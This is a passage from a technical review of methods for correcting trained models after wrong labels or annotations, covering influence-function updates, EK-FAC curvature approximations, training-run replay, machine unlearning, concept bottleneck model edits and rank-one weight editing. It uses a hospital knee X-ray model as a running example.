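$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \tau\Big[\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla\ell(\tilde z;\hat\theta) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)\Big]$$

In the three-point example, the right value of $\tau$ is 1/14. With $\tau = 0.01$ the slope rises only to 0.45, and with $\tau = 0.2$ it overshoots to 2.16. When a model has many parameters, no single value is right for all of them. The inverse Hessian gives longer steps in directions where the loss curves less, whereas $\tau$ scales every direction equally. The developer also has to choose $\tau$ by trial and error, using a separate measure of whether the correction worked.

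This update is closely related to fine-tuning. At the old minimum, the gradients of all the original records add up to zero, so swapping some labels leaves a total gradient equal to the bracket in the formula. The first-order update is therefore the first step of ordinary gradient descent on the whole corrected dataset, and it takes little computation because the unchanged records cancel out. The hospital group would have to process only the several hundred corrected files, which helps if it no longer has the tens of thousands of others. After this step, the parameters are no longer at the old minimum, so the unchanged records no longer cancel out and a second exact step would need all the data.

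### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

The second-order update uses the inverse of the Hessian, which has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters. Warnecke and colleagues applied the update to a linear model with about 2,000 parameters in less than a second. Their image network has 1.8 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 3.2 trillion entries and fill 13 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take far longer than retraining the network.

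The update requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, the gradient difference $v$. Because $v$ sums the differences for all the changed labels, one such product covers them all. Software can also multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the Hessian. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with the vector, and differentiates the resulting number. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

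That gives $Hv$, whereas the update needs $H^{-1}v$. One way to bridge the gap is an iterative solver, which starts from $v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1}$$

With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer of 2. The values converge only if the curvature is positive and not too large, so developers first scale the loss down, which leaves its minimum in the same place. Each repetition can estimate $H$ from a small random sample of records. For a logistic regression model that recognised handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 repetitions with one record each, a total of 50,000 draws from 55,000 training images. Thousands of repetitions may still take as much computation as a short fine-tuning run.

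Deep networks add a further difficulty because their curvature can be close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very large step. A yes-or-no record contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so a network that has fitted its labels closely has a very flat loss in many directions. Some curvatures may even be negative. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature before inverting. For example, a gradient of 0.01 along a direction with curvature 0.001 gives a step of 10 without damping, but about 0.1 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

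Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that, for a network that has not reached a minimum, the damped formula approximates a model adjusted for the new data but kept close to the old model's parameters and predictions. This model may differ from one trained from scratch.

The same paper avoids iterative solving by using a compact approximation of the curvature called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It begins by treating each layer of the network separately, ignoring any interaction between the weights of different layers. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. But for one example, the gradient of those weights is just the layer's inputs multiplied by the gradients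 at its outputs. If the inputs and the output gradients vary independently of each other, two much smaller matrices describe the curvature. One, $A$, records how the inputs vary together, and the other, $S$, does the same for the output gradients. Each has about a million entries. If $V$ is the gradient difference for the layer, arranged as a grid in the same shape as the weights, the product with the inverse is

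$$S^{-1}\,V A^{-1}$$

The independence assumption is crude, and EK-FAC partly corrects for it. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define directions in the space of the layer's weights. The simpler method, K-FAC, approximates the curvature along each direction as the product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead measures the curvature by averaging the squared component of the gradient in that direction, which requires storing one number per weight. To apply the inverse, the program expresses $V$ in these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back into changes to the weights.

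Finding the eigenvectors takes the most computation, but the developer has to do it only once. After that, each correction takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training gradient, as long as the parameters have not moved far. The gradients used to measure the curvature are computed with labels sampled from the model's own predictions rather than the training labels, so the wrong spur marks can distort the curvature only through their effect on the trained parameters.

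*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that EK-FAC offered the best balance of accuracy and computation among the methods tested on a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers. Preparing the factors took 1.17 hours. A method based on the Hessian's largest eigenvalues gave poor estimates and required about 120 times as much computation for each pair of examples. Leaving out the attention layers, which combine information from different words, lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and saved about a quarter of the time per estimate. These scores measure how well a method estimates the effect of training examples on predictions. An error that hardly matters when ranking examples by that effect could matter more when a developer adds the estimated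 change to the weights.

### Flipped labels and a memorised telephone number

Koh and Liang used the formula mainly to explain predictions and find suspicious data. Warnecke and colleagues turned it into a general method for repairing models after their labels or input features change, and they describe the method as the first of its kind.

The formula is most reliable on linear models, where it also saves the least time. In tests that removed features, not labels, retraining a malware classifier took 6.8 seconds and the second-order update took 0.6. For a spam filter with 4,902 features, the update took 5.4 seconds, longer than the 1.5 seconds for retraining. Inverting the Hessian took about 90% of the update's running time on the malware data. A developer who keeps the inverse can reuse it for later corrections, though they will be somewhat less accurate.

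The test on labels used a deep network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The researchers chose pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, and swapped the labels of random images between them. The network's accuracy was 87% with clean labels and fell by an average of about ten percentage points after the swaps. The researchers then gave each method the correct labels. Because of memory limits, they applied their updates in batches of 512 images and changed only the last, fully connected layers.

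With 2,500 flipped labels (5% of the training set), both updates brought the network close to its clean accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of flips grew, and at 10,000 (20%) neither update restored it adequately. Fine-tuning for one pass over the corrected data did about as well as the updates throughout. Only the sharded method, SISA, was unaffected by the number of flips, because it retrained every shard on the corrected labels. It was the slowest method and the least accurate overall.

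Retraining took over 15 minutes, while the first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update took 20.8 seconds, so even the slower update was more than 40 times faster. Fine-tuning also took about 10 seconds, so speed alone is no reason to choose an update over it. In a further test with 5,000 flipped labels, the researchers enlarged the network from 1.8 million to 42 million parameters. Accuracy after the update stayed about the same, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the network's size.

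The same methods gave very different results when used to remove a secret. Warnecke and colleagues trained a language model with 3.3 million parameters to predict the next character in *Alice in Wonderland*, after inserting many copies of a sentence in which Alice gives a telephone number. The trained model completed the sentence with the right number. To remove the number, they replaced its digits in the training text with a phrase such as "into the garden". This changed both the inputs (the preceding characters) and the labels (the next character), because a language model's training text supplies both.

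They measured the result with an exposure score, which is high if the model assigns the secret number a much higher probability than other strings of the same length. Before correction, the average score was between 43 and 109, depending on the length of the number. One pass of fine-tuning left it between 31 and 57, high enough for an attacker to recover the number. Both updates brought it below 0.001. After one second-order update, the model completed the sentence with "My telephone number is mad!" instead of repeating the replacement phrase.

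Fine-tuning kept the language model's general accuracy high, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the repair had failed. The updates removed the number, but accuracy on ordinary text began to fall as more records were affected. The researchers recommend the first-order update when fewer than about 1,000 records are affected.

Warnecke and colleagues observe that the outcome of fine-tuning depended on the order of the training data, but they don't fully explain why it failed on the number and not on the photographs. The difference most likely comes from the rest of the training data. Every pass over CIFAR-10 includes thousands of correctly labelled cats, which help the model unlearn that cats are trucks. Hardly anything else in *Alice in Wonderland* affects which digits the model predicts after "My telephone number is", so a pass over the book leaves most of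 what it learned about them in place. The updates use only the gradients of the changed records, so the rest of the book doesn't dilute them.

The two tests also differ in strictness. A network can classify new photographs well even if it retains some trace of the wrong labels, because the right class only has to score higher than the others. A secret is still at risk if the model gives the right digits even a modestly higher probability than billions of alternatives.

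The setup of the telephone test somewhat favored the updates over fine-tuning. For each number, the researchers tried three replacement phrases and reported the one with the lowest exposure, though the others also made extraction difficult. They also propose using the exposure score to set $\tau$. Fine-tuning had only one pass, although they say more passes do not easily solve the problem.

The false spur marks are more like the flipped photographs. The hospital group has plenty of correctly marked knees and wants better grades for new patients. On this evidence, a one-step update has no clear advantage over a short run of fine-tuning unless most of the original data is gone. If the model had memorised a patient's name from a report, the update would be the better choice.

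### Replaying the training run

The updates so far start from the final parameters and don't use the training steps that led to them. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) uses the whole training run. During the original training, the developer saves the parameters $\theta_t$ and the gradient at every step $t$. After the correction, DeltaGrad restarts from the same initial parameters and follows a new path $\theta'_t$, which stays near the old one if only a few records have changed.

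The costly part of each new step is the gradient over the original data at the new parameters. DeltaGrad estimates it from the saved gradient and the distance between the two paths, where $L$ is the average loss on the original data and $B_t$ is an approximate Hessian:

$$\nabla L(\theta'_t) \approx \nabla L(\theta_t) + B_t\,(\theta'_t - \theta_t)$$

The program never has to compute $B_t$ in full. It infers the product in the formula from how the gradients differed between the two paths at a few recent steps where it calculated them exactly. It then subtracts the exact gradients of the wrong records, adds those of the corrected ones, and takes an ordinary training step:

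$$\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta\Big[\nabla L(\theta'_t) - \frac1n\sum_{z \in Z}\nabla\ell(z;\theta'_t) + \frac1n\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z}\nabla\ell(\tilde z;\theta'_t)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. To stop errors from building up, the program computes the full gradient exactly during an initial period and at regular intervals afterwards. If it does so every fifth step, the replay is up to about five times faster than retraining. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson report speed-ups of up to 6.5 times with negligible loss of accuracy, on problems that included two-layer networks. Their error bound covers only models whose loss has a single minimum.

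Unlike the one-step formula, a replay doesn't require the old model to have reached a minimum. It also uses the original starting point and data order, so it estimates one particular retrained model rather than any of the many that different random choices would give. However, it requires a lot of storage. Saving the parameters and gradient of a network with 1.8 million parameters over 10,000 steps takes about 144 gigabytes at four bytes per number. As with SISA, the developer must also plan for this before training starts.

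DeltaGrad was written for adding and deleting records. In CHEF, Wu and colleagues adapted it to label cleaning by treating each corrected label as a deletion followed by an addition. The corrected record replaces the old one in the same batches, and each round of cleaning replays the training path saved in the previous round. They applied this to logistic regression models that classified the outputs of a large pretrained network, whose weights stayed fixed. In each of six datasets they cleaned 100 labels, ten at a time, using their influence formula to choose the records and the new labels.

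Updating the model was up to 7.5 times faster than retraining it. The table compares F1 scores on test data. The scores for the two cleaned models are averages over repeated runs.

| Task | No cleaning | Cleaning with full retraining | Cleaning with fast update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (lung opacity) | 0.6284 | 0.6293 | 0.6292 |
| Chest X-rays (enlarged heart) | 0.5244 | 0.5300 | 0.5295 |
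| Retinal photographs | 0.5565 | 0.5582 | 0.5610 |
| Fashion photographs | 0.5140 | 0.5181 | 0.5195 |
| Statements about public figures | 0.6595 | 0.6609 | 0.6609 |
| Tweets about airlines | 0.6485 | 0.6697 | 0.6597 |

Wu and colleagues call the two cleaned models almost equivalent, and their scores are close. But cleaning improved on the uncleaned model only slightly, so even a small difference between the cleaned models can be a large share of the gain. On the tweets, where cleaning helped most, the fast update lost nearly half of the improvement. Part of that loss may come from the choice of records, because slightly different parameters lead the formula to select different labels in later rounds. In the other five tasks, the fast update kept about 90% of the gain or more, and in two of them it did slightly better than retraining.

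The same arrangement would suit the hospital group, which could keep the image-processing layers fixed and correct only a final logistic regression layer that predicts spurs. That layer's loss has a single minimum, so both the one-step update and the replay would be well justified. However, the correction would not change the fixed layers, so some of the error could remain there if the group originally trained them on the false marks too. Hu and colleagues apply the influence-function approach to both parts of a concept bottleneck model in turn.

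### Computing the changes in advance

If corrections arrive one at a time, the developer could calculate their effects in advance. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for deletion by tracking how the parameters would have differed at each training step if a given record had been absent. Whenever the record is in the current batch, its gradient, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size, is added to the difference. Every step also multiplies the existing difference by $(I - \eta H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's batch, because the changed parameters alter the other records' gradients. To delete a record, the developer adds its final difference vector to the model's parameters, which takes milliseconds. To delete several, the developer adds the vector for each one.

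This method doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a model at the minimum of its loss. However, it requires a lot of preparation, because the computation grows with the square of the number of records. For a network with 1.8 million parameters, storing a vector for each of 50,000 images would take 360 gigabytes.

The same idea could handle corrections if each vector tracked the difference between the gradients for the wrong label and the right one. A yes-or-no label such as bone spurs can only be corrected to its opposite, so one vector per record would still be enough, but with ten classes each record would need nine vectors.

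Recent work on influence functions has also focused on deletion. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) trained image networks on data with wrong labels, then subtracted the estimated effect of the mislabeled records without retraining. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the result was only about 0.5% short of retraining. This is encouraging for deep networks, though the test covered only deletion.

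*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) proposes similar one-step updates for "label repairing" and deletion as future work. In its experiments on four image datasets, influence estimates scored between 0.43 and 0.50 for agreement with the models' actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement at that level is useful for ranking records but a weak basis for changing a model's parameters without checking the result on held-out data.

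All these updates need a list of the wrong labels, and the gradients used to compute the updates can help produce that list. The audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* uses a few numbers from each training example's gradient in the finished model. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, after the network had fitted at least 99% of its wrong labels, the audit ranked a wrong label above a right one 94% to 96% of the time. Rankings based on the loss or on an example's influence on itself did so 73% to 76% of the time. The hospital group could run this audit on its finished model, have a radiologist supply the right marks for the flagged knees, and then compute the update from the same model.

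## Corrected annotations in concept bottleneck models

The updates in the previous section treat a model as one set of parameters fitted to one set of labels. The hospital group's concept bottleneck model has two sets of parameters. The group first trains the concept predictor $g$ to predict the readers' marks, then trains the label predictor $f$ to predict the grade from the output of $g$. A false spur mark therefore harms both predictors. It trains $g$ to predict spurs on healthy knees, and it gives $f$ examples in which high spur scores go with a grade of 0, so $f$ learns to give spurs too little weight.

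Correcting the mark has to undo both effects in the same order. Hu and colleagues apply the influence function first to $g$ and then to $f$. Lin and colleagues reuse both formulas in their 2026 extension of the method.

### Updating one predictor, then the other

Both papers test the method on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used. Four of the ten concepts there are spurs, one for each side of the thigh bone and the shin bone. Two others describe narrowing of the joint space, and the last four describe hardening of the bone. A reader who marks spurs all around a healthy knee has therefore made four wrong entries in one record. Let $S$ be the list of wrong entries, each a pair $(i,j)$ of a record and a concept, and let $c_{ij}$ be the wrong mark and $\tilde c_{ij}$ the right one. With $\ell_C$ for the loss on a single concept, the edited concept predictor is

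$$\bar g = \hat g - H_g^{-1} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \Big[\nabla_g\, \ell_C(\hat g(x_i), \tilde c_{ij}) - \nabla_g\, \ell_C(\hat g(x_i), c_{ij})\Big]$$

This is the label-swap update from the previous section, applied to individual marks instead of whole records. The knee's correct marks drop out of the sum because their gradients are the same before and after the correction.

The effects spread further than the sum suggests. All ten concepts share most of the layers in $g$, so the update can shift the spur scores of every knee in the training set, and the other nine scores too. Those scores are the inputs of $f$. The second formula therefore has to cover all $n$ records, including those whose marks were right all along:

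$$\bar f = \hat f - H_f^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\nabla_f\, \ell_Y(\hat f(\bar g(x_i)), y_i) - \nabla_f\, \ell_Y(\hat f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_Y$ is the loss on the unchanged grade $y_i$. If $f$ was at the minimum of its loss, the second terms sum to zero, and the first terms measure how badly the old label predictor fits the new concept values.

Take three knees with grades 0, 1 and 2, and let $f$ multiply a single spur score by a weight $w$. The old $g$ gives them spur scores of 1, 1 and 2, where the first score is the product of false marks. Least squares then gives $w = 5/6$. Suppose the edit to $g$ lowers the first score to 0, as it should. The scores now equal the grades, so the right weight is 1, and an unchanged $f$ would still grade the third knee at 1.67 instead of 2. With squared-error loss, the gradient at the old weight is now −5/6 and the old curvature is 6, so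 the formula gives

$$\bar w = \frac56 + \frac{5/6}{6} = \frac{35}{36} \approx 0.97$$

This is close to 1 but not exact, because changing the inputs, unlike changing the labels, alters the curvature. The curvature drops from 6 to 5, but the formula still divides by 6.

Refitting $f$ from scratch gives exactly 1, and Lin and colleagues recommend doing so. Their concept predictor is a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, whereas a linear label predictor for ten concepts and four grades has 44. They add that errors in the edited $g$ carry over into $f$ in ways that are hard to analyse, so their theoretical error bound covers $g$ alone. Refitting also saves the hospital group almost as much time as the formula would, because the formula too requires running every training image through the edited $g$. Refitting $f$ cannot repair any remaining error in $g$, but it adds no approximation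 of its own. The algorithm Lin and colleagues give for their method nevertheless uses the formula.

Either way, the group needs all its original X-rays and grades, not just the corrected files, because the second part of the model depends on the first.

### Dropping a concept or a whole record

Sometimes a correction means removing a whole concept from the model. The hospital group might want to do this if it decides that its readers never agreed on what counts as hardening of the bone. Lin and colleagues give the example of a demographic attribute that a model for predicting pandemic outcomes should not have used.

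Removing one of ten concepts leaves $g$ with one fewer output and $f$ with one fewer input, so the old and new parameters no longer match one to one. An influence function estimates how far existing parameters move, so it does not apply when the number of parameters changes. Both papers therefore keep the tenth output but fix its weights in the last layer of $g$ at zero, so that it always outputs 0. This padded model is the same size as the old one and gives the same values for the other nine concepts as the nine-concept model. The update can then move the old parameters towards those of the padded model, and the developer deletes the row of zeros at the end.

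The padding does not change the predictions because $f$ is linear. If the grade is 0.4 times the spur score plus 0.6 times the narrowing score, setting the spur score to 0 leaves 0.6 times the narrowing score, the same as deleting the spur term. The weight on a zero input does not affect the loss either, so training the padded $f$ gives the same predictions as training the smaller one.

The method can also delete or add whole records by using only the old or only the new gradients, respectively, in the update to $g$. This changes both the size of the training set for the label predictor $f$ and the predictor's inputs. Both papers handle these changes separately, first adjusting $f$ for the deleted or added records with the old concept values, and then adjusting the result for the new values.

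### What an override leaves unrepaired

Both papers contrast their method with test-time intervention, which leaves the faulty concept predictor in place, so the error can recur. Hu and colleagues suggest collecting cases the model repeatedly gets wrong, adding the corrected versions to the training data, and updating the model without retraining it.

For a new patient, this would be an addition rather than a correction, since the training set has no earlier record of that knee to replace. The record needs a trustworthy grade as well as trustworthy marks. Lin and colleagues tested additions, but with ordinary records. They trained on 90% of the data and then added the other 10%. The resulting F1 score on the knee data was 0.881, compared with 0.880 for retraining. Neither paper tests whether adding a batch of overridden cases stops the error from recurring.

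Wrong annotations can also damage the label predictor, and then even perfect overrides don't fully restore accuracy. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models on photographs of 200 bird species after randomly flipping some of the 112 yes-or-no attributes recorded for each image. They then replaced every predicted attribute of the test images with its true value. With these overrides, a model trained on clean annotations reached 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 95.7% when 20% of the training annotations had been flipped and 53.1% when 40% had been flipped, which is below the 74.3% that the clean model achieved without overrides. Since the concept values were all correct, the remaining errors came from the label predictor $f$.

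In their main experiments, Park and colleagues trained $f$ directly on the recorded annotations, so its inputs included the flipped ones. A developer who trained $f$ this way would correct it by replacing those inputs in the affected records, and would not need to edit $g$ first. In either arrangement, repairing $g$ alone leaves part of the damage.

### Matching retraining after very small changes

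For their main test of corrected annotations, Lin and colleagues picked 3% of the records at random and flipped one concept label in each. They compared full retraining with the two-stage update, both in its plain form and with the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature. Besides the knee and bird datasets, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and Derm7pt, a small set of skin images for diagnosing melanoma. The last column of the table follows from the number of concepts in each dataset.

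| Dataset | Retrained F1 | Plain update F1 | EK-FAC update F1 | Share of all annotations flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.3% |
| Birds | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.03% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.383 | 0.360 | 0.383 | 0.09% |
| Skin images | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.4% |

On the knee data, the EK-FAC update took about 2.4 minutes and retraining took 298, so the update was more than 120 times faster. The F1 scores differed by 0.002, less than the variation of about 0.005 between repeated retraining runs. On the bird data, the F1 scores differed by 0.005. Lin and colleagues give a smaller difference in their discussion because they use the edited model's score from the earlier paper. The two papers report identical retraining scores and times for the first three datasets, so the 2026 results for those datasets are not an independent replication.

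Neither the table nor its counterpart in Hu and colleagues' paper has a row for the uncorrected model. This is a serious omission, because flipping so few annotations may hardly have affected the score. On the knee data, retraining after deleting 3% of the records gave an F1 of 0.881, only 0.001 below the retrained score in the table. Having one wrong annotation out of ten in 3% of the records probably makes even less difference, so the uncorrected model may well have scored about 0.88 too.

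In that case, leaving the model unchanged would have done as well as the EK-FAC update. The plain update did worse than both retraining and the EK-FAC update on every dataset, which suggests that a badly estimated edit can do harm. So the comparison can reveal a harmful edit, but it can't distinguish a useful edit from no edit. This matters especially because the method uses damping, which shrinks the update.

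The description of the experiment also does not make clear whether the update repaired flipped annotations or introduced the flips into a model trained on correct ones. Both cases use the same formula and test how well it imitates retraining, but only repairing errors would show that correcting annotations improves a model.

Both papers also lack a comparison with fine-tuning, which matched the one-step updates on Warnecke and colleagues' mislabelled photographs. For the hospital group, the obvious alternative is a short fine-tuning run on the corrected marks, followed by refitting $f$.

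### Evidence that the edits change the model

Other experiments in the two papers compare the model before and after an edit. One uses a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given record was in its training data. A higher score means the record looks more like training data. For 200 training photographs of birds, the average score was 0.0635 before the edit, compared with 0.0495 for photographs the model had never trained on. After the edit deleted the 200 photographs, their average fell to 0.0521. This closed about 81% of the gap, so the edit clearly had an effect on the model.

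Hu and colleagues also tested removing whole concepts from the bird model, using the influence formula to rank its 112 attributes by importance. Removing the ten most important attributes lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, while removing the ten least important changed it by less than 0.005. The edited and retrained models stayed within 0.005 of each other throughout, so for the important concepts the approximation error could be as much as a fifth of the edit's effect. That error is small in absolute terms, but larger than the near-identical scores in the main table suggest.

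Lin and colleagues corrupted the bird data more heavily to test whether an edit can repair a damaged model. In one version, they gave 10% of the training photographs the wrong species label, and the resulting model had an accuracy of about 0.773. They then used the update to delete those photographs, which raised accuracy to about 0.796 and F1 from about 0.769 to 0.782. This experiment includes the uncorrected model, so it does show a benefit. Lin and colleagues write that the edit keeps over 99% of the gain from retraining. Accuracy rose by only 0.023, so this would require the edited and retrained models' accuracies to differ by no more than about 0.0002. In their test of repeated edits, they report a gap of "< 0.002" for the same kind of corruption, which guarantees only about 92% of the gain.

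This result, however, comes from an update that removed photographs with wrong species labels instead of correcting the labels. The papers also describe their tests with corrupted concept annotations mainly as removing the bad annotations, although Lin and colleagues use "removed/corrected" when describing repeated edits. So the clearest evidence of improvement comes from deleting records, while the main test of changed annotations has no uncorrected model for comparison. Deletion and correction can have quite different effects, as the earlier single-record example showed.

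### How much wrong annotations matter

Wrong species labels did the most harm in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but Park and colleagues found the opposite on the same bird dataset. Flipping attributes alone lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both attributes and species labels, while wrong species labels alone did little harm. Park and colleagues suggest that a linear $f$ has too few parameters to fit many wrong species labels, and that most of the learning happens in $g$. Accuracy fell by 16.6% with 10% of the attributes flipped, from 74.3% to 50.4% with 20% flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped.

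*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that standard concept bottleneck models lose significant accuracy when trained on randomly flipped concept labels, except on a dataset of animal photographs. A different loss function made the models much more resistant to the flips. That would help a developer who expects label errors before training, but the hospital group has already trained its model.

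The amount of corruption may explain the disagreement over the birds. Lin and colleagues say they flipped 10% of the individual annotations, which was enough to cause a large loss in Park and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment, but they say the clean-up removed one annotation from 1% of the photographs in each of ten rounds. That adds up to one of 112 attributes in a tenth of the photographs, or about 0.09% of all annotations. If the corruption was that light, we would expect wrong species labels to matter more.

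Random flips may also poorly represent the hospital group's errors. When Park and colleagues flipped attributes evenly, about 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species these included all five of the attributes that most influenced the prediction. The false spur marks are more concentrated, because one reader made the same mistake on several hundred knees. They could therefore affect the model much more than the same number of scattered flips. Correcting them could then improve the model more, but it would also require a larger update, which is harder to estimate in one step.

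### Ten edits in a row

A hospital that keeps reviewing old files will correct its model more than once. Each update assumes that the model is at the minimum of its loss, but an approximate update leaves the model only near that minimum, so errors could build up over successive updates.

Lin and colleagues tested this on the corrupted bird data by cleaning up 1% at a time over ten rounds. They applied each edit to the previously edited model and retrained a separate model after every round for comparison. When the edits deleted photographs with wrong species labels, accuracy rose from about 0.773 to 0.796, and the edited model ended within 0.002 of the retrained one. When the edits removed whole concepts, the edited model scored consistently lower than the retrained one, but the gap did not widen over the rounds.

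Ten rounds of 1% add up to a 10% change, about the size of the largest single edits in the papers. When those edits changed records or annotations, the edited model's F1 stayed within about 0.0025 of the retrained model's. The experiment therefore supports splitting a clean-up of that size into batches. It doesn't test the dozens of updates a model might go through over several years, and Lin and colleagues say that very large changes might still call for periodic retraining.

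## Rewriting the weights that produce an error

The one-step updates and replays described so far all try to match the model that retraining would produce. If particular weights produce a mistake, a developer can instead find those weights and change them until the model gives the right output, whether or not retraining would have led to the same parameters. This requires only a handful of corrected examples and little or none of the original training set, whereas the two-stage update for concept bottleneck models requires every original X-ray.

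The retrained model may also not always be the right target. Suppose one of the hospital group's scanners prints a small logo in the corner of each image, and the group used that scanner mostly for healthy knees. The model may learn to treat the logo as a sign of health. The labels are all correct, so there is nothing to fix in the data, and retraining would teach the same shortcut. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) argues for editing weights directly because models pick up unintended rules even from carefully curated data.

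### A layer as a memory

To change one rule without disturbing the others, a developer needs to know roughly how a layer stores them. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treat a layer as a memory that stores values under keys. The layer multiplies an input vector $k$ (the key) by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output vector $v = Wk$ (the value). In an image network, each key describes one small area of the picture, and the same key tends to match similar things in different pictures. One key might represent the top of a tower, and its value the shapes that belong there.

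To correct an error, the developer picks the key $k^*$ that leads to it and the value $v^*$ that this key should have. The new matrix $W'$ must give that value and otherwise change the outputs for the existing keys $k_i$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \|W'k_i - Wk_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*$$

Let $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ be the sum of the outer products of the existing keys. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector $\Lambda$ of multipliers for the constraint, gives $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, and therefore

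$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The vector $C^{-1}k^*$ is the edit direction. Every row of the change to the weight matrix is a multiple of it, so this is called a rank-one edit. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the dot product of $k$ with the edit direction, so a key at right angles to that direction keeps its old output. The direction does not depend on the new value, and the developer can compute $C$ once and reuse it for later edits.

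For example, let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The existing keys are (1,0) and (1,1), and the second should now give (1,0). Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k^* = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The old output for the second key is too large by 1 in its second entry, so $\Lambda$ is (0,−1) and the new matrix is

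$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second key now gives (1,0). The first key still gives (1,0) because it is at right angles to the edit direction. A simpler edit along (1,1) would also have fixed the second key, but it would have changed the first key's output to (1,−0.5). Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ removes the part of the edit direction that the two keys share.

With more keys than dimensions, it is usually impossible to change one key's output without changing any others. Suppose the output for a third key, (0,1), should also stay the same. Since (1,1) is the sum of the other two keys, any matrix's output for it is the sum of their outputs, so changing it must change at least one of theirs. The formula now gives an edit along (1,1), which shifts the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) by half a unit each.

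The formula also weights each key by how often it occurs. If (1,0) is nine times as common as each of the others, its output shifts by only 0.1, while the output for (0,1) shifts by 0.9. The edit therefore changes the outputs for common features less than those for rare ones. This is the normal case, because a real layer might receive many thousands of 512-dimensional keys. After an edit to the knee model, the hospital group should check uncommon conditions separately, because average accuracy could hide the damage.

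Most layers also apply nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so the formula for $\Lambda$ no longer holds. Bau and colleagues keep the edit direction and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. If an edit covers many keys, such as all those in a patch of the image, they allow several directions.

### From image generators to classifiers

Bau and colleagues developed the method for networks that generate pictures. In their interface, a user copies part of one generated image, such as a rider's helmet, and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The user then marks a few more horses' heads, which set the edit direction. The edit takes about eight seconds, and the generator then puts hats on horses in new images too. Adjusting all the network's weights to fit the same examples worked less well, because a network with so many free parameters could reproduce the examples without learning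 the general rule.

Santurkar and colleagues applied the same edit to an ImageNet classifier that often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and made a copy with snow texture in place of the road. The keys came from the snowy copy, just before the chosen layer, and the values came from the original, just after it, so the edited layer responded to snow as it had responded to road. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of vehicles in snow across several classes, while fine-tuning on the same pair brought no improvement. Among 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer images classified correctly.

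Another test used a model that mistook household objects for iPods when someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on them. Editing one layer using a single pair of images, with and without the text, was enough to remove all of these errors. Fine-tuning that layer and all later ones also removed many of them, but it tended to damage the model's behaviour elsewhere.

The edit doesn't use class labels, so it is poorly suited to correcting them. The hospital group cannot simply feed in its corrected spur marks, and must know what in the image triggers the false prediction. If the careless reader mistook a certain kind of shadow for a spur, the group could paint out the shadow in one X-ray and edit the network to treat the original and the altered version alike. If the false marks have nothing visible in common, the group cannot make such a pair.

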